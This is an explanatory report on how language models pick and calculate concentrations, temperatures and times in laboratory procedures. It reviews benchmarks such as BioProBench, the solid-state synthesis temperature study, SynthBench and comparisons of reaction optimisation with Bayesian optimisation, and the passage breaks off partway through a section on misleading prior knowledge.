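# How language models choose and calculate the numbers in laboratory procedures

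## Which numbers does a laboratory procedure contain, and how are they determined?

A laboratory procedure, or protocol, is a written sequence of steps for preparing, treating or measuring a sample. Most steps include numbers: how much of each ingredient to add, at what temperature, for how long. Scientists now also get these numbers from large language models, programs that learn to continue a piece of writing by training on very large collections of text. A wrong number can ruin a sample or waste a week of work. The accuracy of these numbers also matters for AI safety, because assessments of whether a model could help someone do dangerous laboratory work depend partly on whether its procedures would succeed in practice.

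In this report, a parameter is a number with a unit that a procedure specifies, such as 37 °C, 30 min or 150 mM. After reading 530 protocols, Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho drew up a checklist of what a protocol should state (*A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, 2018). A centrifugation step needs a time, a temperature and a speed, and a recipe for a solution needs the initial and final concentration of each ingredient. Authors often leave these values vague. "Room temperature" can mean anything from 15 to 25 °C under the pharmacopoeia definition that Giraldo and colleagues use. *Combining ontologies and workflows to design formal protocols for biological laboratories* notes that an instruction to dry DNA "briefly" could mean 30 seconds or 10 minutes, and proposes giving a single value or an admissible range instead. An experienced reader supplies the missing value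 from memory, but a model that writes a procedure must either state a number or repeat the vague wording.

### Where the numbers come from

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA, has parameters of every kind. In each of its repeated temperature cycles, heat first separates the two DNA strands. Short pieces of DNA called primers then attach to either end of the target at a lower temperature, a step called annealing. An enzyme, often Taq polymerase, then extends the primers into new strands.

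Some of the numbers are conventional values, which a scientist recalls or looks up rather than calculates. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* (2012), a protocol for students in the video journal JoVE, typically starts with one minute at 94 °C. *Guidelines for PCR Optimization with Taq DNA Polymerase*, from the laboratory enzyme supplier New England Biolabs, recommends two minutes at 95 °C. The heat has to separate the DNA strands without destroying the enzyme. A range of temperatures and times will do this, and established practice has settled on particular values within that range.

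A stated concentration can also be ambiguous because conventions differ. The JoVE protocol uses a total of 200 µM of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, or 50 µM of each of the four. New England Biolabs gives 200 µM as the typical concentration of each one. Both concentrations can work, though the lower one favours accurate copying over yield. But anyone who interprets "200 µM nucleotides" in one recipe using the other's definition will be off by a factor of four.

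Derived values are calculated from other parameters. For example, a 50 µl reaction needs 8 µl of a 25 mM magnesium stock to reach 4.0 mM magnesium. It also needs 5 µl of buffer, 1 µl of nucleotides, 1 µl of each of the two primers, and 0.5 µl each of template DNA and enzyme. These volumes total 17 µl, so the remaining 33 µl is water.

Equipment limits some of these values. The smallest pipette on the JoVE protocol's equipment list covers 1 to 10 µl, but each reaction needs only 0.5 µl of template and 0.5 µl of enzyme. The protocol recommends mixing the shared ingredients for all tubes at once, with 10% extra, so ten reactions need 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 µl of enzyme, which the pipette can measure. The template may differ from tube to tube, so it may have to be added separately. One could dilute it twofold, add 1 µl, and cut the water to 32.5 µl, which changes two derived values to suit the pipette.

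The enzyme line probably also contains a mistake. It specifies 0.5 µl of a stock at 0.5 units/µl, which supplies 0.25 units, half the minimum of the 0.5 to 2.5 units that the protocol recommends. New England Biolabs' *Taq DNA Polymerase with Standard Taq Buffer* lists 0.25 µl for 1.25 units, which implies a stock of 5 units/µl. At that concentration, the JoVE recipe would supply 2.5 units, the top of its range, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If so, this protocol, which people wrote for teaching, contains an order-of-magnitude error, meaning a value wrong by a factor of ten or more.

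The last kind is the value found by trial. Annealing temperature usually starts out as a derived value. The simplest formula, which *Exploring Genetic Diversity*, a study of plant DNA markers, sets out, estimates the temperature at which a primer comes off its target:

Tm = 2(A + T) + 4(G + C)

The letters count the bases in the primer. For a primer of 20 bases, ten of them G or C, the formula gives a melting temperature of 60 °C. *Polymerase Chain Reaction* sets the annealing step about 5 °C lower, at 55 °C. But the formula ignores the order of the bases and everything else in the tube, so scientists test temperatures around the estimate. *A Double-Stranded Aptamer for Highly Sensitive Fluorescent Detection of Glutathione S-Transferases* reports a run at ten annealing temperatures from 55.2 to 64.6 °C. The researchers compared the products on a gel and chose 60.4 °C. The magnesium concentration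 also has to be tested. The plant study found 2 mM most effective for its primers, while the JoVE protocol needed 4.0 mM for one of its targets.

### Amounts, concentrations and dilutions

Chemists count molecules in moles, one mole being about 6.022 × 10²³ of them. The molar mass M of a substance is the mass of one mole, in grams per mole, so a mass m contains the amount

n = m/M

Dividing that amount by a volume gives the molarity, or amount concentration:

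c = n/V

IUPAC's *amount concentration* (2025), an entry in the standard dictionary of chemical terms, specifies that the volume used to calculate a concentration is that of the finished mixture, not that of the water added. The usual unit is moles per litre, which chemists also write as M, the same letter they use for molar mass. The prefixes m, µ and n each make the unit a further thousand times smaller, so 1 M = 1,000 mM = 1,000,000 µM.

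Mass concentration is mass divided by volume, and biologists often use it for proteins. Dividing it by the molar mass converts it to molarity. A protein with a molar mass of 50,000 g/mol at 1 mg/mL (1 g/L) has a molarity of 1/50,000 mol/L, or 20 µM.

Dilution changes the concentration and leaves the amount of dissolved substance alone, as CAUL OER Collective's *Foundations of Biomedical Science* stresses. Concentration times volume is therefore the same before and after:

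C₁V₁ = C₂V₂

The dilution formula is a special case of a rule for mixing any two solutions. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti (2021), in *A Language for Modeling And Optimizing Experimental Biological Protocols*, describe a sample by its concentrations, volume and temperature. Mixing samples a and b gives each substance the concentration (CₐVₐ + C_bV_b)/(Vₐ + V_b), before any reaction takes place. If b is pure water, C_b is zero and the rule reduces to the dilution formula. Their language allows waiting times to be unknowns, and software then chooses the values that give the best result in a model of the reaction. An earlier version, by Abate, Cardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Biological Protocols with Formal Semantics*, treats dispensed volumes and waiting times as random quantities, because pipettes and people are imprecise.

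The dilution factor is the final volume divided by the volume of sample added, so 100 µL made up to 1 mL is a tenfold dilution. The shorthand "1:5" is ambiguous, because some writers use it for one part sample in five parts total and others for one part sample plus five parts diluent, which is a sixfold dilution. A serial dilution repeats a step, each time starting from the previous tube. Six tenfold steps, each of 100 µL into 900 µL, dilute a sample a millionfold, whereas doing it in a single step would mean putting 1 µL into a litre. Errors compound over the steps. If the pipette delivers 5% too little at all six transfers, the last tube ends up about 24% too weak.

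When substances react, the limiting reagent is the one that runs out first. The number of equivalents of another reagent is its amount in moles divided by that of the limiting reagent. Suppose a scientist wants to attach a fluorescent dye to the protein above, which is the limiting reagent. One millilitre of protein at 20 µM contains 20 nmol, so ten equivalents of dye are 200 nmol, or 20 µl of a 10 mM stock.

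### A buffer worked in full

Take a common task: 500 mL of a buffer with 50 mM Tris, which holds the pH steady, and 150 mM sodium chloride. The shelf has a 1 M stock of Tris, already at the right pH, and a 5 M stock of sodium chloride. Solving C₁V₁ = C₂V₂ for the volume of each stock gives

Tris: 50 mM × 500 mL / 1,000 mM = 25 mL

sodium chloride: 150 mM × 500 mL / 5,000 mM = 15 mL

water: 500 − 25 − 15 = 460 mL

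| Number | Chosen or derived | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mL | chosen | how much buffer the experiment will use |
| 50 mM Tris, 150 mM sodium chloride | chosen | conventional values |
| 1 M and 5 M | chosen earlier | the stocks on the shelf |
| 25 mL and 15 mL | derived | final concentrations, final volume and stocks |
| 460 mL water | derived | whatever volume is left |

In practice, a scientist adds most of the water and then fills up to the 500 mL mark, because the volumes of different liquids do not add up exactly. As a quick check, 15 mL of 5 M stock contains 75 mmol of salt, which gives 150 mM in 500 mL. Without a stock solution, the scientist weighs out the same 75 mmol of salt. From n = m/M, the mass is 0.075 mol × 58.44 g/mol = 4.38 g.

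Mistakes in making this buffer can be very different. Someone who reads 150 mM as 150 µM will add 15 µl of salt stock instead of 15 mL, and the buffer will have a thousandth of the intended salt. Someone else might add the correct 25 mL and 15 mL to a full 500 mL of water, which brings the total to 540 mL and the concentrations to 46 mM and 139 mM. This is a set-up error, a calculation done correctly on the wrong relation or inputs. The 7% shortfall would make no noticeable difference in many experiments.

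### How far a number can drift

Whether they notice depends on tolerance, the range within which a parameter can vary without spoiling the result. Restriction enzymes, for example, cut DNA at particular sequences, and a typical digest takes an hour. But New England Biolabs' *Time-Saver Qualified Restriction Enzymes* allows anything from 5–15 minutes to overnight for more than 200 of the company's enzymes, roughly a hundredfold range. Other enzymes cut just as fast but cannot be left overnight. Primer concentration in PCR can also vary widely. The supplier's Taq recipe uses 0.2 µM and allows 0.05 to 1 µM.

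The limits on annealing temperature can be much stricter. *Establishing a TaqMan qPCR method for identification and quantification of Fritillaria hupehensis* describes a PCR test that detects one medicinal plant when it adulterates another. At 60 and 61 °C, the test also gave a signal for the wrong plant. The false signal was gone at 62 °C, and the test still worked well at 66 °C, which the researchers adopted. The annealing temperature for this test therefore has to be at least 62 °C, but it can be several degrees higher with little loss of performance.

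A tolerance also does not carry over from one assay to the next, as two PCR kits for DNA profiling show. The kit in *The Validation of a Single Multiplex Typing System With 45 Y-STR Markers* gave complete profiles from 56 to 62 °C but lost some markers at 64 °C, which is 4 °C above its optimum. *Validation of a multiplex amplification system of 19 autosomal STRs* reports that the other kit lost no markers and produced no false products within 4 °C of its 58 °C optimum, although the signals became less even.

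A protocol's wording is a poor guide to how exact a number needs to be. To get a small ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, a routine step in cloning, New England Biolabs' *High Efficiency Transformation Protocol* (2012) prescribes a heat shock at "exactly 42°C for exactly 30 seconds". The company's *High Efficiency Transformation (C2523)* prescribes exactly 20 seconds for another strain. Its later *Enhancing Competent Cell Transformation Efficiency* (2025) gives 10–30 seconds and explains that the right time and temperature depend on the volume and the vessel. *A comparison and optimization of methods and factors affecting the transformation* reports no significant difference between 45 and 90 seconds in any of six strains. Those cells were different and prepared differently, so 90 seconds may still be too long for the company's cells. But "exactly" evidently does not mean that a few seconds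 either way will ruin the experiment. A model that learns from protocols encounters the number and the word "exactly" far more often than a measured range.

Sometimes the yield falls gradually, with no sharp limit. According to the 2025 note, the yield halves for every 10 minutes cut from the 30 minutes on ice before the heat shock, and for every 15 minutes cut from the hour of recovery afterwards. The supplier's five-minute version keeps 2 minutes on ice and skips the recovery, which would reduce the yield about 110-fold if the two effects multiplied, but the note reports a tenfold reduction.

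### How a model produces a number, and how a benchmark scores it

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text a few characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. The model produces numbers the same way as words, sometimes one digit or group of digits at a time. This may be enough to get a conventional value right, since "37 °C" follows "incubate at" in many protocols. The 15 mL in the buffer is harder because it depends on the stock, and few texts contain that exact combination of volumes and concentrations.

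Models therefore often write out their reasoning before the answer, so that they can use each intermediate result to work out the next. Many have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much of this text they generate. Models can also use tools. The model writes an instruction for a calculator, a program or a database, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text. A calculator will divide 75,000 by 5,000 correctly, but it can't check whether 5,000 was the right value for the stock. If a value has to be found by trial, the model can use recall and arithmetic only to suggest a starting point and a sensible range to test.

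Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If the answer is a single number, a program can compare it with a reference value and accept anything within a set margin. For free text, the grader usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for the buffer might give two points for using the right stocks and three for the right volumes. An answer with 150 mL of salt stock would still earn two of the five points, even though the buffer would contain ten times the intended amount of salt. Other tasks test whether a model can find a known error, such as the 150 mL, that researchers have inserted into a sound procedure. The altered procedure is called a perturbed protocol.

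Setting the margin also takes laboratory knowledge. A margin of 1% suits the 15 mL of salt stock, because that volume has one right answer. The same margin around a primer concentration of 0.2 µM would reject other concentrations that work well in the laboratory. A margin of 5 °C around the 66 °C of the *Fritillaria* test would accept 61 °C, a temperature at which the test detects the wrong plant.

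## How well do models choose concentrations, temperatures and times from what they already know?

If a scientist asks a model for a PCR protocol but gives no annealing temperature, the model can fill the gap in several ways. It can recall a common value, such as 55 °C. It can work by analogy, taking 58 °C from a published protocol for a similar gene. It can estimate a value from principles, by applying the melting-temperature formula to the primers and subtracting 5 °C. It can also ask the user for more information, such as which enzyme they have.

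The answer alone often does not show whether the model recalled a number or calculated it. For a 20-base primer with ten G or C bases, the formula gives 55 °C, which is also the common value. With 14 G or C bases it gives 63 °C, so an answer of 55 °C would point to recall and 63 °C to calculation. A test can distinguish the two by using cases like the second, where they give different numbers, or it can rule out recall by using unpublished experiments. Most of the available tests do neither. None of the tests below lets the model ask a question, and all of them concern a single choice made before any experimental result comes back.

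### Filling in the published value

The largest set of questions about parameters comes from *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025). They collected 26,933 biology protocols from six sources, including Nature Protocols and protocols.io, and had a language model turn passages from them into multiple-choice questions, each with a gap in the passage and five options for filling it. Of these questions, 28,046, roughly one per protocol, are about parameters such as times and temperatures. Others are about reagents and their doses, or about operations. The project has since cut the collection to 22,413 protocols so that all of it is openly licensed, according to its project card.

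The test set has about 1,000 questions of all three kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 70.3% correct, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 67.8%. GPT-4o got 63.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 57.9%. Random guessing among five options gives 20%, so a model would match Gemini's score by answering 63% of the questions correctly and guessing at random on the rest. Three small models trained on biomedical text scored between 20% and 28%, partly because they often failed to give a usable answer.

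These scores combine the three kinds of question, so accuracy on parameters alone may be higher or lower. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier. The project card mentions later tests of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and lists quantitative precision among the areas where performance drops. The 2026 conference version of *BioProBench* reports the same weakness.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret. One sample question is about a settling time, with options of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. The source protocol uses 30 minutes, so only that answer earns the point, and 10 and 40 minutes count as equally wrong. But settling usually has a minimum time and no sharp maximum. If the material has settled after 20 minutes, every option from 20 minutes up will work, and only 10 minutes will spoil the step.

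A model could also easily pick the right answer, 30 minutes, for the wrong reason. It may have memorized this protocol, or it may pick 30 minutes because that time is very common in protocols. It could also pick the middle of the evenly spaced options because question-writers tend to put wrong options on both sides of the right one.

Liu and colleagues designed the wrong options to resemble confusions that occur in real laboratories. This makes the correct answers harder to guess, but a more plausible wrong option is also more likely to be a value that would work. Biologists reviewed a random 10% of the benchmark's items, concentrating on safety, terminology and scientific validity. Their stated focus did not include whether a wrong option might also work.

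The multiple-choice format works better for parameters with a narrow tolerance. A question about the *Fritillaria* test that offered 60 °C and 66 °C would have a clear right answer, because the test detects the wrong plant at 60 °C. For parameters with a wide tolerance, the score probably understates how many of the model's choices would work. But writing a procedure from scratch is harder than answering the benchmark's questions, because the model has no list of five options to choose from.

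The BioPro project page lists 85.1% for the team's own agent, which looks things up in the same collection of protocols, 15 points higher than the best model without it. The models therefore probably missed many of the points because they couldn't recall particular documents, and a scientist who has the document doesn't need a model to guess the number.

A newer evaluation scores parameters in full procedures, which is closer to ordinary use. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a system that writes and adapts experiments for a laboratory robot. Its developers compared it with a retrieval system by running each with four language models on 47 tasks, which produced 376 procedures. Each procedure is scored out of 100, and ten of those points depend on how many of the source's parameters it keeps. The scorers group the parameters, calculate the fraction kept in each group, average the fractions and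 multiply by ten. For example, a procedure that keeps all four parameters in one group and one of two in another gets 7.5 points, because the average of 1 and 0.5 is 0.75.

This also measures agreement with a source, so a procedure loses credit for replacing a 30-minute incubation with an equally good 40-minute one, but not for copying a misprint. Neither evaluation shows how often a model's own choice of concentration or incubation time would work in the lab.

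### How far off is a chosen temperature?

The distance between a model's answer and the published value is more informative than a mark of right or wrong. The best data of this kind come from ceramics. In solid-state synthesis, a scientist mixes powders and heats them twice. The first heating, calcination, turns the mixture into the desired compound. The second, sintering, is usually hotter and fuses the grains into a dense solid.

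Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, tested seven language models on 1,000 published recipes. Each prompt contained the chemical reaction and 40 other recipes as examples, and the model had to supply the temperatures. The researchers then calculated the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|predicted₁ − published₁| + … + |predicted_N − published_N|) / N

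If three predictions are off by 20, 30 and 250 °C, in either direction, the mean absolute error is 100 °C. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean absolute error of 101 °C for sintering and 127 °C for calcination. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is to predict the average temperature regardless of the chemistry.

| Method | Sintering error (°C) | Calcination error (°C) |
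|---|---|---|
| Average temperature every time | 192 | 177 |
| Decision trees trained on published recipes | 126 | 136 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 131 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 105 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 101 | 127 |
| Best average of three language models | 96 | 123 |
| SyntMTE, trained only on recipes that GPT-4.1 wrote | 89 | 113 |
| SyntMTE, trained on those and published recipes | 73 | 98 |

The best language models cut the error of the uninformed guess by almost half for sintering, but by less than a third for calcination. They also beat decision trees, a standard statistical method, without special training. SyntMTE, a small model built for this task, did better still.

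Some predictions were off by much more than the average error. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 142 °C for Gemini's sintering temperatures. The reference values also have problems, because the software that extracted them from papers sometimes misread the text. One of the example recipes has a sintering temperature of 1,549.85 °C, which is implausibly precise for a furnace setting and is probably 1,823 K converted to Celsius.

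Whether an error of 100 °C matters depends on the material. Prein and colleagues discuss a ceramic of lithium, lanthanum, zirconium and oxygen that is used in solid-state batteries. Scientists sinter the version with added tantalum at 1,100 to 1,150 °C, about 100 °C below what the plain version needs. The version with bismuth instead needs only around 900 °C. A language model's typical error is about as large as the effect of adding tantalum, and twice the width of the range that scientists use for that version. For this ceramic, the model's number would be a reasonable starting point for a series of trials, but not reliable enough to use without them.

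### Recall or analogy?

The recipes in this test came from published papers that may have been in the language models' training data. Prein and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores. At first glance, then, the errors in the table could come from imperfect recall of those papers.

But another part of the study suggests that the models have learned more than individual recipes. The team had GPT-4.1 write recipes for up to 10,000 varied compounds, none overlapping with the test recipes, and trained SyntMTE only on these. SyntMTE then predicted the test temperatures with errors of 89 and 113 °C, compared with 105 and 126 °C for GPT-4.1 itself. A second small model, CrabNet, got nearly the same result. Neither could have memorised the test recipes, so they must have learned general patterns from GPT-4.1's recipes, such as which families of compounds need more heat. They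 probably did better than GPT-4.1 because training on thousands of recipes averages out its individual errors.

This is fairly good evidence for analogy, or at least for a sense of what similar materials require. It does not show that GPT-4.1 estimated anything from physical principles, or how much it relied on memory when it answered the test questions itself.

Some of the generated recipes had very low temperatures because GPT-4.1 had proposed the wrong kind of route, one that takes place in solution and needs no furnace. The temperatures may have been reasonable for that route. The researchers required at least 300 °C for calcination and 500 °C for sintering, which removed 925 of 29,473 recipes, about 3%.

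### One answer where practice has many

A single model's answers can also vary less than published procedures do. Prein and colleagues compared 24 published recipes for barium titanate, a common ceramic in electronics, with 24 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published temperatures and times varied widely and formed more than one cluster, while Gemini's answers bunched around the average. Taken together, eight answers from each of three models matched the published spread much better, including a cluster of sintering temperatures near 1,200 °C.

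The bunching may be partly due to sampling temperature, a setting unrelated to laboratory temperature that controls how often a language model picks something other than the most probable token. The team reports using 0.1 for every model, which makes a model give the same answer most of the time. A higher setting might have given a wider spread. In any case, a user who asks once gets one number, with no sign that published practice varies by hundreds of degrees. Asking several models would help a little, though the spread of their answers would reflect what scientists have tried rather than a measured tolerance.

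Times were harder to evaluate than temperatures. The researchers also asked the models for heating times, but left them out of the main comparison because they depend heavily on personal preference. A furnace can run for six hours or overnight, and both may work. In 15 of the published recipes that the team used as examples, sintering times ranged from 2 to 72 hours. Of the ten GPT-4.1 recipes that the team printed, six had a sintering time of exactly 6 hours, which looks like a conventional value and may be adequate. The average published sintering time was 10.8 hours, and giving that average every time would have produced an error of 8.5 hours. An error that large reflects scientists' habits more than how much time a ceramic needs.

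### How a specialised system chooses

ASKCOS, a free program for planning the synthesis of small molecules, takes a different approach to recommending reaction conditions (Tu, Choure and colleagues, *ASKCOS*, 2025). The user enters the starting materials and the product, and the program returns several sets of conditions to choose from. It makes four separate predictions: the catalysts, reagents and solvents; the temperature; the equivalents of each starting material; and the equivalents of everything else.

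ASKCOS predicts temperature using binned classification, which divides the scale into intervals and gives each one a probability. This works well when chemists run the same reaction at different temperatures. Suppose half the recorded examples of a reaction ran at 25 °C and half at 100 °C. A classifier can give both intervals a high probability, whereas a model trained to minimise squared error would predict 62.5 °C, a temperature not used in any of the examples.

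For equivalents, ASKCOS does predict quantities directly, using multi-target regression, which predicts several numbers in one calculation. It might predict 1.0 for the limiting reagent, 1.2 for the other starting material and 0.05 for a catalyst. The averaging problem can return here. If some chemists use 0.05 equivalents of a substance as a catalyst and others use 2 equivalents as a reagent, a value in between may suit neither purpose. Tu and colleagues describe the version that predicts equivalents as experimental.

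A language model is closer to the classifier in this respect, because it assigns probabilities to tokens and so can favour two separate values. But ordinary training ignores numerical distance. If the text has 800 °C, the training loss is no lower when the model favours 790 than when it favours 300. Prein and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to predicting quantities for this reason, although it helps that published temperatures are nearly always round numbers.

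ASKCOS also learns from past reactions, so it shares some of the weaknesses of recall. Tu and colleagues warn that its models may repeat popular patterns in the data without understanding the underlying science, and they intend the program to assist chemists, not replace them. Unlike a language model that gives only a number, ASKCOS gives chemists something to check, because it returns alternatives and, for some of its functions, links to the published reactions behind a suggestion.

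### Judging conditions instead of choosing them

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) ruled out direct recall in *onepot-Bench 0* by using unpublished results. The SynthBench part of the benchmark uses experiments from the automated chemistry laboratory of onepot AI, the company they work for. It covers eight common classes of reaction, with 40 successes and 40 failures in each. The model has to predict whether each reaction worked from the starting materials, the intended product and the conditions, including catalyst, solvent, temperature and duration.

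SynthBench questions already give the temperature and time, so they test whether a model can judge conditions rather than choose the numbers. They are still relevant because a model that chooses conditions well should usually be able to recognise ones that will fail.

The 12 language models did poorly. Always predicting success would score 50%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 65%. The three OpenAI models averaged between 52% and 56%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that converts a weighted sum of each reaction's features into a probability, averaged 76%. It beat every language model in seven of the eight reaction classes. In the eighth, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% and logistic regression 68%, a difference of only one or two of the 80 reactions in the class.

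Most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often. On Suzuki couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon fragments, all three OpenAI models scored exactly 50% at every level of reasoning effort, the same score they would get by predicting success every time. The published literature may have contributed to this, because chemists report far more successes than failures.

The comparison with logistic regression is slightly unfair to the language models. Wang and colleagues trained the regression on their company's data, so it had information about what works on this laboratory's equipment that the language models lacked. The result shows how valuable such local data is, and a language model with access to it might do much better.

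More reasoning did not make up for the missing data. Claude Opus 5 scored 65% at low effort, 64% at medium and 62% at high, and GPT-5.5 fell from 56% to 53%. If the models could work out the outcome from chemical principles, longer reasoning should have helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the necessary knowledge and intuition, and argue that nobody can generally deduce the outcome of a reaction without experience of similar ones.

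A second SynthBench task comes closer to testing how models choose. The model sees two Suzuki couplings that differed only in the catalyst, one of which worked, and has to pick the better catalyst. No model did significantly better than chance. But with only 95 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish a model with a true accuracy of 55% from one that guessed. The researchers also picked this reaction because it is very sensitive to the conditions, so the result is little evidence of how models would do on the many steps in a routine protocol where a wide range of values will work.

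People find this kind of prediction hard too. In *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, a test of predicting experimental outcomes, human experts were right about 20% of the time and models 14% to 26% of the time. Low scores on such tests therefore partly reflect how much scientists have to learn by trial.

### Missing information and misplaced confidence

Some errors occur because the prompt leaves out information that affects the answer. Prein and colleagues cite an experiment on barium titanate in which an extra hour of grinding the powders lowered the required calcination temperature by more than 100 °C. Their prompts gave the reaction but not the grinding time. Two laboratories could both correctly report temperatures 100 °C apart for the same reaction, and a model could not predict both from the same prompt, however much chemistry it knew. This may be one reason calcination errors were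 larger than sintering errors relative to the simple baseline.

A good technician would ask how long the powder had been ground. A model could likewise ask the user, or state the grinding time it assumed next to the number. None of these tests gives credit for either, although a reply such as "it depends on the grinding time" might be more useful to the scientist than a confident answer of 1,000 °C.

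A model also needs some indication of when its answer is doubtful, so that it can decide when to ask. Liu and colleagues measured this on their multiple-choice questions with the Brier score. In its usual form, this is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.195. A confidence of 70% on every question would have scored 0.209, so the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.340, and would have scored 0.244 with a confidence of 58% on every question.

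The models in *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* had the same problem when predicting experiments. Even when their stated confidence was very high, their predictions were right only about 20% of the time. A scientist who takes a temperature or a concentration from a model therefore can't use its stated confidence to decide which numbers to check. It is better to decide by how much error the procedure can tolerate. A short trial is worth running for a temperature that has to be right within a few degrees, but seldom for a settling time that can safely run over.

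## Do models choose better values once they see experimental results?

A scientist who gets a weak PCR product at an annealing temperature of 55 °C will usually change the temperature and run the reaction again. SynthBench and the other tests above gave the model only one choice, but a language model can work by trial and error if it receives the outcome of each attempt. In tests of this kind, the models' choices improve, but it is less clear whether they improve faster than those of ordinary statistical software. A large comparison in 2025 mostly favoured the language models, but another in 2026 did not.

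### How the loop works

The first prompt gives the model a quantity to maximise, such as yield, and the parameters it may change. The model proposes one or more sets of conditions, called a batch. A person or robot then runs the experiments, or, in a simulated test, software looks up the yields in a table of past experiments. The results go into the next prompt, and the model proposes another batch. This repeats until the maximum number of experiments has been run. The model itself does not change between rounds, so it can learn only from the results in its prompt.

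Language models are usually compared with Bayesian optimisation, which *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes as the algorithm of choice for many tasks of this kind in chemistry. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested condition, the model gives a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the tested conditions. A rule called an acquisition function combines μ and σ into a score. The software tests the condition with the highest score, adds the result and refits the model.

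Suppose the best PCR signal so far is 70 on a scale of 100, at 60 °C, and three temperatures are left to choose from. These numbers are invented.

| Temperature | Predicted signal μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 2σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 °C | 62 | 5 | 72 | 0.1 |
| 62 °C | 68 | 8 | 84 | 2.3 |
| 66 °C | 50 | 20 | 90 | 1.7 |

The upper confidence bound rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty, here 2σ, to each prediction and picks the highest total. It chooses 66 °C, where the predicted signal is low but very uncertain. Expected improvement, another common rule, calculates how much a new result would beat 70 on average, counting any worse result as zero. It chooses 62 °C. If the software tries 66 °C and gets a signal of 30, that result lowers both the predictions for nearby temperatures and their uncertainty, so the software will probably try 62 °C next.

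Standard Bayesian optimisation uses no knowledge of PCR and treats 62 °C as just a number between 60 and 66. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about annealing temperatures, but nothing in the loop requires it to track uncertainty.

### The 2025 comparison

In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation and with random choice. They used six published datasets of 648 to 5,684 measurements each, in which chemists had tested the available combinations of ingredients and conditions. Each method had 20 rounds to find the best combination, and the team repeated the search 20 times per dataset.

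Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did significantly better than Bayesian optimisation on two of the harder datasets, a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction and a reductive amination, both of which form carbon–nitrogen bonds. Bayesian optimisation did well on both datasets for Suzuki couplings, though one was so easy that random choice typically reached almost 100%, so it hardly distinguishes the methods. Bayesian optimisation also had an advantage on the one dataset with two goals, making more of the desired product and less of a by-product.

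Prior knowledge matters most when good conditions are rare and only a few experiments can be run. The Buchwald–Hartwig dataset has 4,608 combinations, so 20 experiments cover about 0.4% of them. Bayesian optimisation has to use some of those 20 to find out which ingredients are promising, whereas a language model can start with ones that usually work. To compensate for the missing knowledge, chemists can give the optimisation software numerical descriptions of each molecule. In the study, these descriptions improved the results on one dataset and worsened them on two others.

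Some language models also wasted experiments by often repeating combinations, even though the prompt told them never to. Those models tended to settle early on mediocre conditions. Bayesian optimisation software leaves out combinations it has already tested. On the two-goal dataset, which had about three measurements for each combination, the language models may also have put too much weight on a single high result. Several models improved after the researchers gave them the full paper about the reaction, though the paper may also have pointed them to good conditions.

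### What happens without prior knowledge

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's performance comes from what it already knows. They ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets covering chemical reactions, proteins, short peptides, metal catalysts and molecules for solar cells. Each campaign had ten rounds of 3, 5 or 10 experiments, for a total of 30, 50 or 100.

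The researchers used three versions of each prompt. The default version gave the real names and properties of the ingredients. The "alias" version replaced most names with labels such as "ligand4" but kept the properties. The "blind" version removed all scientific information, so the model chose among options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch" without knowing what it was optimising.

They scored each campaign on how good its results were over all ten rounds, which rewards finding good conditions early. If A is the area under the curve of the best result so far, the score is

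score = (A − A_random) / (A_best statistical − A_random)

Random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method for that dataset scores 1. In one set of runs with all five models, the 95% interval for the average score was 0.66 to 0.82 with the default prompt and 0.63 to 0.77 with the blind prompt. With the blind prompt, a model has little information besides the results, so a score of around 0.7 is good evidence that models learn from them. Across the study, prior knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches.

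The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, the peptides and the solar-cell molecules. But averaged over all seven, no setup clearly beat even the average statistical method. These results may differ from the 2025 study's because the two studies compared language models with different statistical methods. MacKnight and colleagues used a general software package, while Akke and colleagues mostly used statistical models that other researchers had already tuned for these datasets, and replaced some that performed poorly. A laboratory starting on a new reaction would not have a tuned model, so the 2025 comparison may be closer to its situation.

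### When prior knowledge is misleading

One of the seven datasets covers a palladium-catalysed reaction whose yield depends heavily on the ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal and changes how it behaves. The best of the 12 ligands, CgMe-PPh, is obscure. A Google Scholar search for its name and "palladium" returns 13 results, compared with about 2,600 for the better-known ligand X-Phos.

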